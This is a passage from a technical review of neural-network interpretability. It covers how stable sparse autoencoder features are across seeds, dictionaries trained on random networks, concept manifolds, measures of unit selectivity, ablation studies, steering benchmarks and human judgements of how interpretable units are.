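A stricter test keeps the size the same and changes only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order. They matched each feature in one dictionary to one in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with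 a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

The share of features found in common between runs was 42% for dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, but only 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. Features that matched across runs were easier to describe on average, but some unmatched ones also had good descriptions, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a clear meaning does not guarantee that another run would find the same feature.

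Gerasimov and colleagues measured how consistently each feature reappeared across 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. They called a feature stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In the main setting, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found less instability than Paulo and Belrose did, but they used different models and layers and compared only decoder directions.

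Stability also varied with the kind of SAE. In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the activation vectors that the dictionary reproduces.

| Kind of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
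| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The unstable features matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for their lower activity, and this still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. 39% of their automatic descriptions contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

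The unstable features are not simply noise, because their directions changed from run to run but largely stayed within the same part of the activation space. If several true features lie in one plane, many sets of directions in that plane would work about equally well, and the set an SAE learns can depend on its starting weights. To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 shared a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. If real features behave this way, the dictionary's axes are partly arbitrary for the same reason as the axes of a linear layer.

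More training reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activation vectors nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

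Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the two sets of features converge as the data grow if the training objective has only one best dictionary and training finds it. Good reconstruction is not evidence that either condition holds.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. It rebuilt the vectors almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This is a step towards a fixed inventory, but a feature that reappears in every run can still be a poor local code. Absorption follows from the training objective, so every run could have the same gap at "short".

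### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If features belong to what a network has learned, an untrained network should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature, and a model then had to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell nearly to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

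This is less strange than it sounds. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums of features, *x* = *Dz*, where *D* contains the directions and *z* the strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*,

which is a sum of the same features with the same strengths along new directions. Words are already sparse, since any one word is absent from most positions in a text, so a random network can pass on a fairly good code for words without having learned anything. Heap and colleagues' simulations suggest that the nonlinear steps may even make the activity sparser.

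In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens, as in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Checking whether a feature reappears across seeds is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared, although the descriptions could still score well.

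Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and held parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. One version froze the decoder directions, another froze the encoder weights, and a third let the decoder directions move but kept their similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or above. The restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fitted the features and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model. These figures don't show that purely random directions succeed, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in other directions, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

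The results on artificial data are harder to dismiss, because the true features were known, and they show that a dictionary can reproduce most of the activity even when most of its entries are wrong. The data mixed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at once, and each SAE was given as many dictionary entries as there were true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in language, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

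The same worry applies to any method that matches a network to a description, including distributed alignment search. That method considers only rotations, and the restriction is important. The AND network from earlier has four hidden vectors, one for each input. An odd program could also compute AND by checking whether the two inputs are equal and whether the first is true, then answering "true" if both hold. Without the restriction to rotations, a researcher could match the network to this program by using a look-up table to assign each hidden vector its own pair of values, such as "equal, first input false" for (0, 0).

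All four pairs occur exactly once, so the researcher can copy "equal" from one run to another, look up the hidden vector for the new pair, and always get the program's answer. The hidden layer therefore passes the test for computing whether its inputs are equal, although it only rotates them and the table supplies the rest of the computation. No rotation can replace the table and pass the test. Copying "equal" from (0, 0) into (1, 0) should produce "true", but the vector for (0, 0) is zero and contributes nothing along any axis, and what remains of the vector for (1, 0) is too small to reach the threshold of 1.8.

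An unrestricted map can match a very wide range of networks to programs that give the same answers, so a good fit is evidence about a network only if the map is simple. An SAE's decoder is simple, since it only adds up directions. But Korznikov and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma had 32 entries for every dimension, which gave the SAE many ways to fit the same vectors.

### Days on a circle

A network does not represent everything as a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a layer of Llama 3.1 8B in which the days of the week lie around a circle, and ages, temperatures, years and colours also form smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. The model uses these manifolds. When the researchers gradually moved an activation vector from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities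 of the corresponding answers also changed smoothly.

The circle of days lies in a plane, and an SAE could cover it in two ways. Since activations cannot be negative, it could use three directions 120 degrees apart and describe every day by the strengths of two of them. It could also use one feature for each day. The seven directions would then be about 51 degrees apart, and those for neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62. This second code is local for days, but a list of the active labels would not show that Thursday follows Wednesday, because that information is in the angles between the directions.

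Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs did something in between. The dictionaries used more features than the shape required, and many of them covered overlapping parts of it. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some features that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others for the decade. The researchers compare this to how groups of neurons represent a value, and it amounts to coarse coding with features instead of units. A "Wednesday" feature may therefore be a good local code for Wednesday and also one part of a distributed code for the day of the week.

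If several features cover one curve, different runs can divide it at different points, which may explain some of the disagreement between seeds. This would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features stay within the same part of the space, though neither study shows that all instability arises this way. Bhalla and colleagues looked for these groups by checking which features tended to be active together or to exclude each other, after allowing for how common each one was. This recovered the groups for temperature and colour without labels. Looking for features with similar directions worked less well, because features that cover different parts of one shape can point in quite different directions.

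The kind of SAE also affects where the divisions fall. In the plane of the weekdays, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle and L1 SAEs by straight boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted from the encoders alone. Both rules can fail, for example when three different things lie along one direction at lengths 1, 2 and 3. They have the same angle, so a rule based on angle cannot separate them. A single threshold can separate the first or the third from the other two, but not the second.

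Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE whose features can have curved boundaries and which can activate a different number of features for each input. It recovered concepts that the standard kinds had missed, but its designers do not expect any one kind of SAE to suit every network. Choosing a TopK SAE therefore partly determines, before training, what the "learned" axes can be.

### Below the level of concepts

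The remaining condition is that the unit plays a part in the network's own processing. A neuron's output goes directly into the next layer's sums, whereas a feature's activation exists only in the SAE, which the researcher runs alongside the network. The next layer receives the whole activation vector. A feature can still correspond to something the network uses, as removing the "short" feature suggests, but researchers have to show this separately for each feature, with the kinds of test described in the next section.

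The SAE also leaves out part of the vector. Chanin and colleagues added back the difference between the original vector and its reconstruction so that inserting the SAE would not change the model's output. This was a reasonable precaution, but the model was then running on labelled features plus an unlabelled remainder. In Leask and colleagues' dictionaries, increasing the number of features 128-fold reduced the squared error by only 58%. Gerasimov and colleagues compared different kinds of SAE, which left between 10 and 17% of the variance unexplained.

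A remainder of this kind would not have surprised Smolensky (1988), who argued in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that descriptions in terms of concepts would always leave something out. The argument was about the intuitive processor, Smolensky's term for whatever produces perception, fluent speech and other skilled behaviour that does not involve consciously following rules. Smolensky rejected the idea that each of its units means roughly what a word means. A connectionist network's operations are very simple, and if its units had simple meanings too, it could do little more than spread activity between associated concepts. That might be enough to model how quickly people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

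Smolensky's alternative was a distributed code for concepts, with units that are "subconceptual". A model of English past tenses, for example, represented the verb "go" as a pattern over fine details of sound, such as a rounded vowel between two particular kinds of neighbour. Exact equations describe how the units affect one another, but how whole patterns affect one another can usually be derived from those equations only approximately. Smolensky concluded that a complete, formal and precise description is generally tractable only at the subconceptual level, though less exact descriptions in terms of concepts can be useful.

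A dictionary of features with word-like labels is close to the network of conceptual units that Smolensky rejected, except that researchers have extracted it from a network of the kind he favoured. The reconstruction error is consistent with his prediction that such a description will be incomplete, but it doesn't prove the prediction. Some of the error arises because the dictionary lacks features that a larger one would include, and better encoders can also reduce it. Many dictionary features are also much finer than concepts, such as those for parts of words, so a dictionary may already be partly a subconceptual description. Smolensky's claim was mainly about how one state leads to the next, whereas reconstruction error measures only how well a dictionary describes a single state.

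The opposite expectation is called the strong feature hypothesis. It is fairly well established that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that the whole computation consists of such features, each of which people can understand by itself, so a long enough list of them would describe the network completely. Paulo and Belrose set out to examine a hope based on something like this hypothesis, that researchers could list all of a model's features and then check, for instance, that the model will never lie.

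The hypothesis is open to doubt even if features are directions. An intermediate result in a computation, such as a count of how many times a procedure has run, could have its own direction without corresponding to anything in the text. Its role would be clear to anyone who understood the procedure, but hard to label from the texts that activate it alone. Some knowledge may also have no feature of its own. A chess program can move its knights correctly without a direction for the knight rule if that rule is implicit in how its weights turn positions into moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, and argued that explicit representations must at some point depend on it, since a system that had to look up a rule for using every rule would never get started.

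The objection about tacit knowledge goes further than the reconstruction error, because it would still apply if the reconstruction were perfect. The knowledge could lie in the rules that describe how features affect one another instead of in the features. Smolensky's view would be in trouble if a network could run on labelled features alone, without the remainder, and if those rules were simple and exact. A dictionary could have a separate entry for every activation vector that ever occurs. It would have no reconstruction error, and its code would be as local as possible, since each vector would activate exactly one feature. But the list of entries would not explain how the network gets from one vector to the next.

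## What selectivity and ablation show about a unit's function

To explain how a network computes each activation vector from the previous one, researchers need to know what each unit or dictionary feature contributes. They usually start by recording what it responds to, and sometimes then remove it to see what goes wrong. These two kinds of evidence often disagree, and how selective a unit or feature appears depends on how researchers measure its responses.

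### Measuring one unit in several ways

The simplest measure of selectivity is precision. Researchers take the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, often the top 60, and calculate what share belong to one class. Bolei Zhou and others used precision on image networks in 2015, and called a unit an "object detector" if more than three quarters of its top images showed the same thing.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the averages of whole classes instead. Let *μ*<sub>max</sub> be the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> its average for all the other classes. The class-mean index is

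(*μ*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*<sub>rest</sub>) / (*μ*<sub>max</sub> + *μ*<sub>rest</sub>).

A unit's selectivity index is 0 if every class produces the same average activity, 0.5 if the favoured class produces three times as much as the other classes do on average, and 1 if only one class activates the unit.

The strictest measure of selectivity, which Bowers and colleagues used to score their letter units, is a unit's lowest activity for any member of a class minus its highest activity for any non-member. The difference is positive only if some threshold separates every member from every non-member.

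Suppose a researcher tests a unit whose activity ranges from 0 to 1 on 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show lighthouses.

| Activity of the unit | Lighthouses | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 9,600 |

The top 60 photographs all show lighthouses, so the unit's precision is 1. Its average activity is 0.66 for lighthouses and 0.024 for the rest, which gives a class-mean index of 0.93. But ten lighthouses do not activate it at all, and 300 other photographs activate it at 0.8, so the gap is 0 − 0.8, or −0.8. Precision leaves out the other 40 lighthouses, and the 300 exceptions barely raise the mean for other photographs because thousands of them produce no response. The gap, by contrast, depends on only two photographs, so one mislabelled image could ruin the score of an otherwise excellent unit.

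A fourth measure, maximum informedness, takes every photograph into account. It is the largest difference, across all possible thresholds, between the share of members above the threshold (the hit rate) and the share of non-members above it (the false-alarm rate). For the lighthouse unit, the best threshold is just below 0.4, which 90% of the lighthouses and 3% of the other photographs exceed, giving a score of 0.87. Even so, 300 of the 390 photographs above that threshold, or 77%, do not show a lighthouse, because other photographs are far more common.

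### The Monarch butterfly units

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared these measures on 5,210 hidden units of AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. Of the 2,239 units they examined in the last hidden layer, 1,487 had a class-mean index above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers they studied had a positive gap.

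One of the best units is in the previous layer and responds to Monarch butterflies. It has a precision of 0.98 and a class-mean index of 0.92, so by the 2015 criterion it is a butterfly detector. But the 59 Monarchs among its top 60 photographs are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs do not activate it at all. Gale and colleagues also calculated what share of a class activates a unit more strongly than any photograph from another class does. The highest share for any unit was 8%, again for Monarchs.

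The butterfly unit carries a good deal of information about Monarchs, though nobody could use it alone to find them. Its maximum informedness was 0.82, which means that at most 18% of the other photographs can have passed its best threshold. Yet Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the photographs above that threshold did not show Monarchs. This share is so high because Monarchs make up fewer than two in a thousand of the photographs, so even a false-alarm rate of 10% would let through 72,000 others.

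Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximization, a popular way to interpret a unit by having a second network generate images that strongly activate it. They generated 100 such images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the output units, each of which stands for one class by design, but for fewer than 5% of the units in two hidden layers. Even for those few hidden units, the object people named matched the class of the unit's most activating photograph only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other. For one unit, people named dogs and the top photograph showed a retriever, but the class that activated the unit most on average was "monitor".

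The researchers then tested three units, from two newer networks, that Network Dissection, the method based on overlapping image areas, had rated best for buses. None reached a precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of zero. These results are evidence against local codes for the 1,000 output classes, but a unit could still be a good local code for something else. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes.

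### Floors and ceilings

Martin made a similar comparison using 9,547 units from 78 smaller networks. The networks had learned to identify iris species from four measurements, read handwritten digits, or classify pictures of clothing. Martin tested the units against thresholds that other researchers had used to count "detectors" or "localist" units.

| Task | Units | Precision above 0.75 | Gap above 0 | Gap above 0.5 |
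|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris species | 4,194 | 4,048 | 2,800 | 99 |
| Digits | 3,529 | 1,403 | 6 | 0 |
| Clothing | 1,824 | 590 | 6 | 0 |

The digit networks contain 1,403 detectors, six or none, depending on the criterion. The score distributions showed no natural break at any of these thresholds, and Martin prefers to treat selectivity as a matter of degree.

Every measure was uninformative over part of its range. Martin set negative gaps to zero, which gave 70% of the units the same score, although some were much more selective than others. Precision and the class-mean index can fail to distinguish units at the top of the range. One unit in a digit network responded to a single image of a 1 and to nothing else, yet it scored perfectly on both. Its maximum informedness was only 0.0009 because it missed all the other 1s. This matters in practice because a fifth of the units were inactive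 for more than 90% of inputs. Maximum informedness is 1 for any unit that separates a class perfectly, whether the gap is 0.93 or less than 0.01. Martin still considers it the most reliable of the four measures, and suggests adding the gap to it to rank the highest-scoring units.

The choice of measure also affects broader conclusions. Smaller networks had more selective units when selectivity was measured by the gap or informedness, but network size made no significant difference to precision or the class-mean index. For one unit in a clothing network, the class-mean index, precision and informedness each indicated a different class.

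All four measures compare one class with everything else, so they can also miss differences among the other classes. Martin describes a unit from the word-list experiments that was most active for words beginning with "l". Its activity was between 0.35 and 0.5 for every word beginning with "d" and below 0.15 for every word beginning with "b". A high score for "l" is accurate but leaves out what the unit's activity indicates about "d" and "b".

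### Removing selective units

Even a perfect measure of selectivity would describe only how a unit responds. To find out whether selective units matter more, Morcos and colleagues fixed each unit's output at zero in turn and measured the rise in the network's error on test images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing the less selective units tended to do more damage.

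The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and selectivity had no relation to importance in the later ones. Martin gives two likely reasons. Units in early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, which help with many classes. Early layers also have fewer units (64 in this network's first layer and 512 in its last), so removing one takes away a larger share of the layer. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units again did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

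Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of the damage. They trained AlexNet to recognize 365 kinds of scene and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Losing one of the 365 classes completely could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points. This explains a weak ablation result in a network with many classes, but it is less convincing for CIFAR-10, where losing one class could lower overall accuracy by up to ten points.

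When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responded to waterfalls, the network's accuracy on waterfalls fell by 50 points. For more than half the units in the same layer, removing the unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. With 365 classes, removing anything will probably lower accuracy on one of them, so they also removed random directions, by randomly rotating the axes and setting single coordinates to zero. The largest drop for any class was smaller than when they removed a unit. Removing the five units that mattered most for a class lowered accuracy on it by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing the same number at random had almost no effect.

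Zhou and colleagues also found that ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less but harmed the worst-affected class more, which reconciles much of their result with that of Morcos and colleagues. But selectivity only partly predicted which class would be worst affected. A classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class identified that class correctly 38% of the time in networks it had not been fitted to, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

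*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective units appear in the first few passes through the data, and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. A network may therefore need selective units while learning but depend on them less afterward.

### Training selectivity up or down

Removing a unit shows how a finished network copes without it, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective to

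classification error − *α* × average class-mean index.

With a positive *α*, training rewards selective units, and with a negative *α* it penalizes them.

They trained ResNet18, an image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. In the ordinary network, with *α* at zero, the average index was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. Lowering the index to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%, and even at 0.12 accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its average index fell by a factor of 20. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and at the highest setting ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

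A network could satisfy the penalty and remain selective by rotating its selective directions away from individual units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective weighted sums of units. These sums also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the network had not simply moved its selectivity out of individual units. But the sums were still more selective than the units, and in the last two convolutional layers the penalty hardly changed the sums' selectivity. Those layers may have kept directions for classes even as their individual units became less selective.

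Martin is also concerned that rewarding the class-mean index might have harmed the networks by producing units that are almost always inactive, since the index gives such units high scores. Leavitt and Morcos had checked for this and found that most units were still active for at least 80% of inputs when accuracy had already fallen. Their results are good evidence that an image network can classify well with little class selectivity in its units. But they don't show that the bed unit does nothing in a network that has learned one, and they concern selectivity for whole classes rather than for beds, wheels or textures.

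### Responding to cars, mattering for deer

Martin examined the link between response and function more directly, by checking whether removing a unit does the most damage to the class that unit responds to most. The network had 704 units in five layers and classified 76% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Martin measured the damage in two ways, as the proportional fall in each class's accuracy and as each class's share of the total drop in correctly classified photographs.

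| Selectivity measure | Favoured class has the largest fall in accuracy | Favoured class has the largest share of lost photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Class-mean index | 20% of units | 31% of units |
| Precision | 17% | 28% |
| Maximum informedness | 20% | 29% |

Choosing among ten classes at random would be right about 10% of the time, so selectivity carries some information, but for most units it indicates the wrong class. Martin also trained a classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's selectivity for all ten classes. When damage was measured as the share of photographs lost, the classifier was right at most 42% of the time, compared with 26% for always naming the most common answer. When damage was measured as the fall in accuracy, it did worse than this baseline.

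The results for individual units are just as mixed. Every selectivity measure associated one unit in the second layer with horses, but removing it made the network misclassify 77% of the deer it had previously recognized. Removing the unit with the highest informedness in the network, 0.72 for cars, had no significant effect on any class. A unit with a precision of 0.97 for cars behaved more as one would expect. Removing it made the network misclassify 15% of the cars it had previously recognized, with little effect on other classes.

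Martin then looked for specialized units, defined as those whose removal eliminated more than 5% of the correct answers for one class, with more than half of the total damage falling on that class. Only 36 units, or about 5%, met both conditions. Their average informedness was 0.32, slightly below the 0.36 average for all units. Some of the photographs misclassified after a unit was removed had activated it only weakly, while others that had activated it to the same degree were still classified correctly.

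Martin suggests that Zhou and colleagues found specialized units more often because their networks had many more classes per unit. AlexNet had about 14 times as many units as Martin's network but between 36 and 100 times as many classes. With fewer units for each class, the network has less room for redundant units.

### Why a harmless removal proves little

This duplication makes it hard to interpret a removal that has no effect. Suppose units A and B each output 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and an output unit reports a cat if their sum is above 0.5. Removing A lowers the sum for a cat from 2 to 1, so the answer does not change. Removing B alone has no effect either, but removing both makes the network miss every cat. Now add a unit C that responds exactly as A and B do, but whose connection to the output unit has a weight of zero. Removing C also has no effect, although the network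 uses A and never uses C. A researcher who records the units' responses and removes them one at a time therefore cannot distinguish C from A and B.

Some training methods encourage this kind of backup. Dropout, for example, switches off a random share of units at each training step, so a network does better if it stores important information in several places. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost almost no training accuracy until the share of units removed exceeded the share that dropout had switched off. It is similarly puzzling that removing the most selective letter unit in the word-list networks caused no errors.

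In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews. As Martin recounts, this unit's activity alone was enough to tell positive reviews from negative ones 92.3% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the whole network. Fixing it at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. Yet when Donnelly and Roegiest later removed the unit, the network's performance barely changed. They could also predict sentiment better from 100 randomly chosen units than from the sentiment unit alone. The unit was therefore sufficient to read and control a review's sentiment, but it wasn't necessary for the network's performance.

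Removing several units together can reveal a backup, if we know which units to remove. There may be too many combinations to test, and removing a large group can impair the network just because it takes away so much of the layer.

The effect of removing a unit can also be hard to interpret, because the researcher has to replace the unit's output with some value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activity did more damage than fixing them at zero. Many ReLU units often output zero, so later layers regularly receive that value, but a unit may rarely output its average. Some of the damage may therefore come from the unusual value rather than from losing information about the input.

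### Labels for dictionary features

Researchers usually label a dictionary feature from the texts that activate it most, which amounts to judging the feature by its precision. Rating examples from the whole range of activity, as Bricken and colleagues did, can reveal false alarms at weaker levels. But it cannot reveal misses, because every example comes from a text on which the feature was active. The feature for words that start with S was not active on "short", and Chanin and colleagues found this miss only because they could list the words on which the feature should have been active.

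For most labels there is no such list. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) instead had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Many easily interpreted features often failed to activate. People who compared the texts confirmed that the new ones resembled the originals, so faulty examples do not explain the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got larger, in all seven kinds of SAE tested. Feature splitting and absorption would both produce this pattern, because they leave each feature with a narrower or less regular set of inputs than its top examples suggest.

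The difference between response and function also applies to features. The encoder determines when a feature is active, while its effect depends on its decoder direction and on what later layers read. Suppose a feature is active exactly when a text mentions lighthouses, and its decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the next layer reads only along (0.8, −0.6), the feature contributes 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, however active it is. The label "mentions lighthouses" would be accurate, but increasing the feature's activation would not change the output.

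In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored each feature on how well it captured a pattern in the input and on how far it changed the output in an understandable way. Few features scored highly on both, so a researcher who picks a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly is likely to pick one that tracks the input but has little effect on what the model writes.

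### Steering against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured both abilities in two Gemma 2 models. It took its concepts from the labels of existing SAE features and compared those features with simpler methods. One of these, difference-in-means, computes a concept's direction by subtracting the average activation vector of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it.

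The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. SAE features averaged 0.695 and difference-in-means 0.942. In the steering test, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and a zero on any of these made the combined score zero. SAE features averaged 0.165 and difference-in-means 0.239. A direction trained for the task reached 0.543, and prompting the model to include the concept reached 0.894.

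The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the other directions came from labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE feature came with a label that might be wrong. The researchers also used the labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, which greatly improved detection but not steering. Poor labels explain much of the failure to detect concepts, but a feature that tracks a concept well can still be a poor way to produce it.

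Steering works better when features are chosen by their effects. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, steering with the remaining ones improved two- to threefold, which made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Some dictionary features are therefore useful for steering, but finding them requires testing their effects, because their labels don't show which ones will work. Ablation hasn't shown a clear advantage for SAEs either, since Li and Subramani found that recurring features were about as specific to a task as recurring neurons.

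### What one can infer from a selective response

A unit's selective response is evidence about the input. The lighthouse unit's activity reaches 0.4 or more for 90% of photographs that show a lighthouse and 3% of those that don't, so activity at that level raises the odds of a lighthouse by a factor of about 30. The resulting probability depends on how common lighthouses are. It is 23% if they appear in 1% of the photographs and 97% if they appear in half. Activity below 0.4 is also evidence, and when half the photographs show lighthouses, it lowers the probability of one to 9%. To make these calculations, a researcher needs a label that comes with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, not just top examples.

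To show that the network uses the unit to recognize lighthouses, the researcher has to intervene, because none of these figures justify that conclusion. If removing the unit harms recognition of lighthouses much more than that of other classes, and more than removing a random direction does, the network depended on the unit in its normal operation, as Zhou and colleagues' network did on the bed unit. If removing it does no harm, the network may have a backup or may never have used the unit. If raising the unit's activation makes a model write about lighthouses, the researcher can use it to control the output, but the model may ordinarily produce the same words in another way, as the review network did when it lost its sentiment unit.

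## Whether local codes are easier for people to understand

If every concept had its own unit, a person could read a network's state from a list of labels, without the hit rates and false-alarm rates needed to interpret a unit that is merely selective for a concept. Page and other localists counted this in favour of local codes. Hinton and colleagues agreed that a local code is easy to understand, because the parts of the network correspond to the parts of the knowledge it represents. They described a local unit as a "handle" to which a modeller can attach a name or another arbitrary property, knowing what the unit stands for.

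But they doubted how much a modeller learns from such handles. People who have put in every connection themselves easily come to think they understand how the network behaves. Hinton and colleagues warned that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of influences among the units.

Suppose a network has one local unit each for chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and "likes onions", and activity spreads between related units. The chimpanzee unit excites the onion unit with a weight of 0.3, while the gorilla and orangutan units each inhibit it with a weight of −0.4. When the chimpanzee unit is active, it also makes the other two ape units half active. The onion unit then receives 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2, or −0.1, so the network's output indicates that chimpanzees do not like onions. Anyone who looked only at the chimpanzee unit's own connection to the onion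 unit would predict the opposite, even though every unit is labeled correctly.

To understand a network, people need to know what each unit stands for and work out from the units and their connections what the network will do. Most experiments have tested only whether people can interpret the units.

### Asking people to judge images

In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with dictionary directions in ResNet50, a network trained to classify photographs. They chose 80 neurons from 43 of its layers. In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron, nine on the left that barely activated it, and two more in the middle. The participant had to pick the middle image that belonged with those on the right, so guessing was correct half the time. The choice is easier when the images on the right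 share one obvious visual pattern than when the neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

For the dictionary version, the researchers took the 300 images that most activated the same neuron and described the layer's activity on them as sums of ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest and chose new images by how strongly they activated it. This dictionary is far smaller than an SAE's and has fewer directions than the layer has units.

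Colin and colleagues recruited 560 people and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed their checks. Each person completed 40 trials, either all with neurons or all with directions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct with dictionary directions | Correct with neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Photographs from similar categories | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
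| Photographs and synthetic images | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% |

The second experiment addressed a weakness in the first. If all the images on the left show monkeys, a participant can succeed by choosing the middle image without a monkey, without knowing what the neuron responds to. The researchers therefore looked for weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones. In their statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.6, 2.5 and 1.5 times as high for directions as for neurons in the three experiments, though the difference between the first two could be due to chance. The advantage of directions grew with depth in all three.

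Colin and colleagues also set each neuron or direction to zero on the images that activated it most, and measured how far the network's score for its answer fell. The score fell further when they removed directions, except in the first of the network's four blocks of layers. This is weaker evidence than the human judgements. The researchers had picked directions that were strong on many images, and each direction can combine the activity of many units, so removing one may take away more activity than removing a neuron does.

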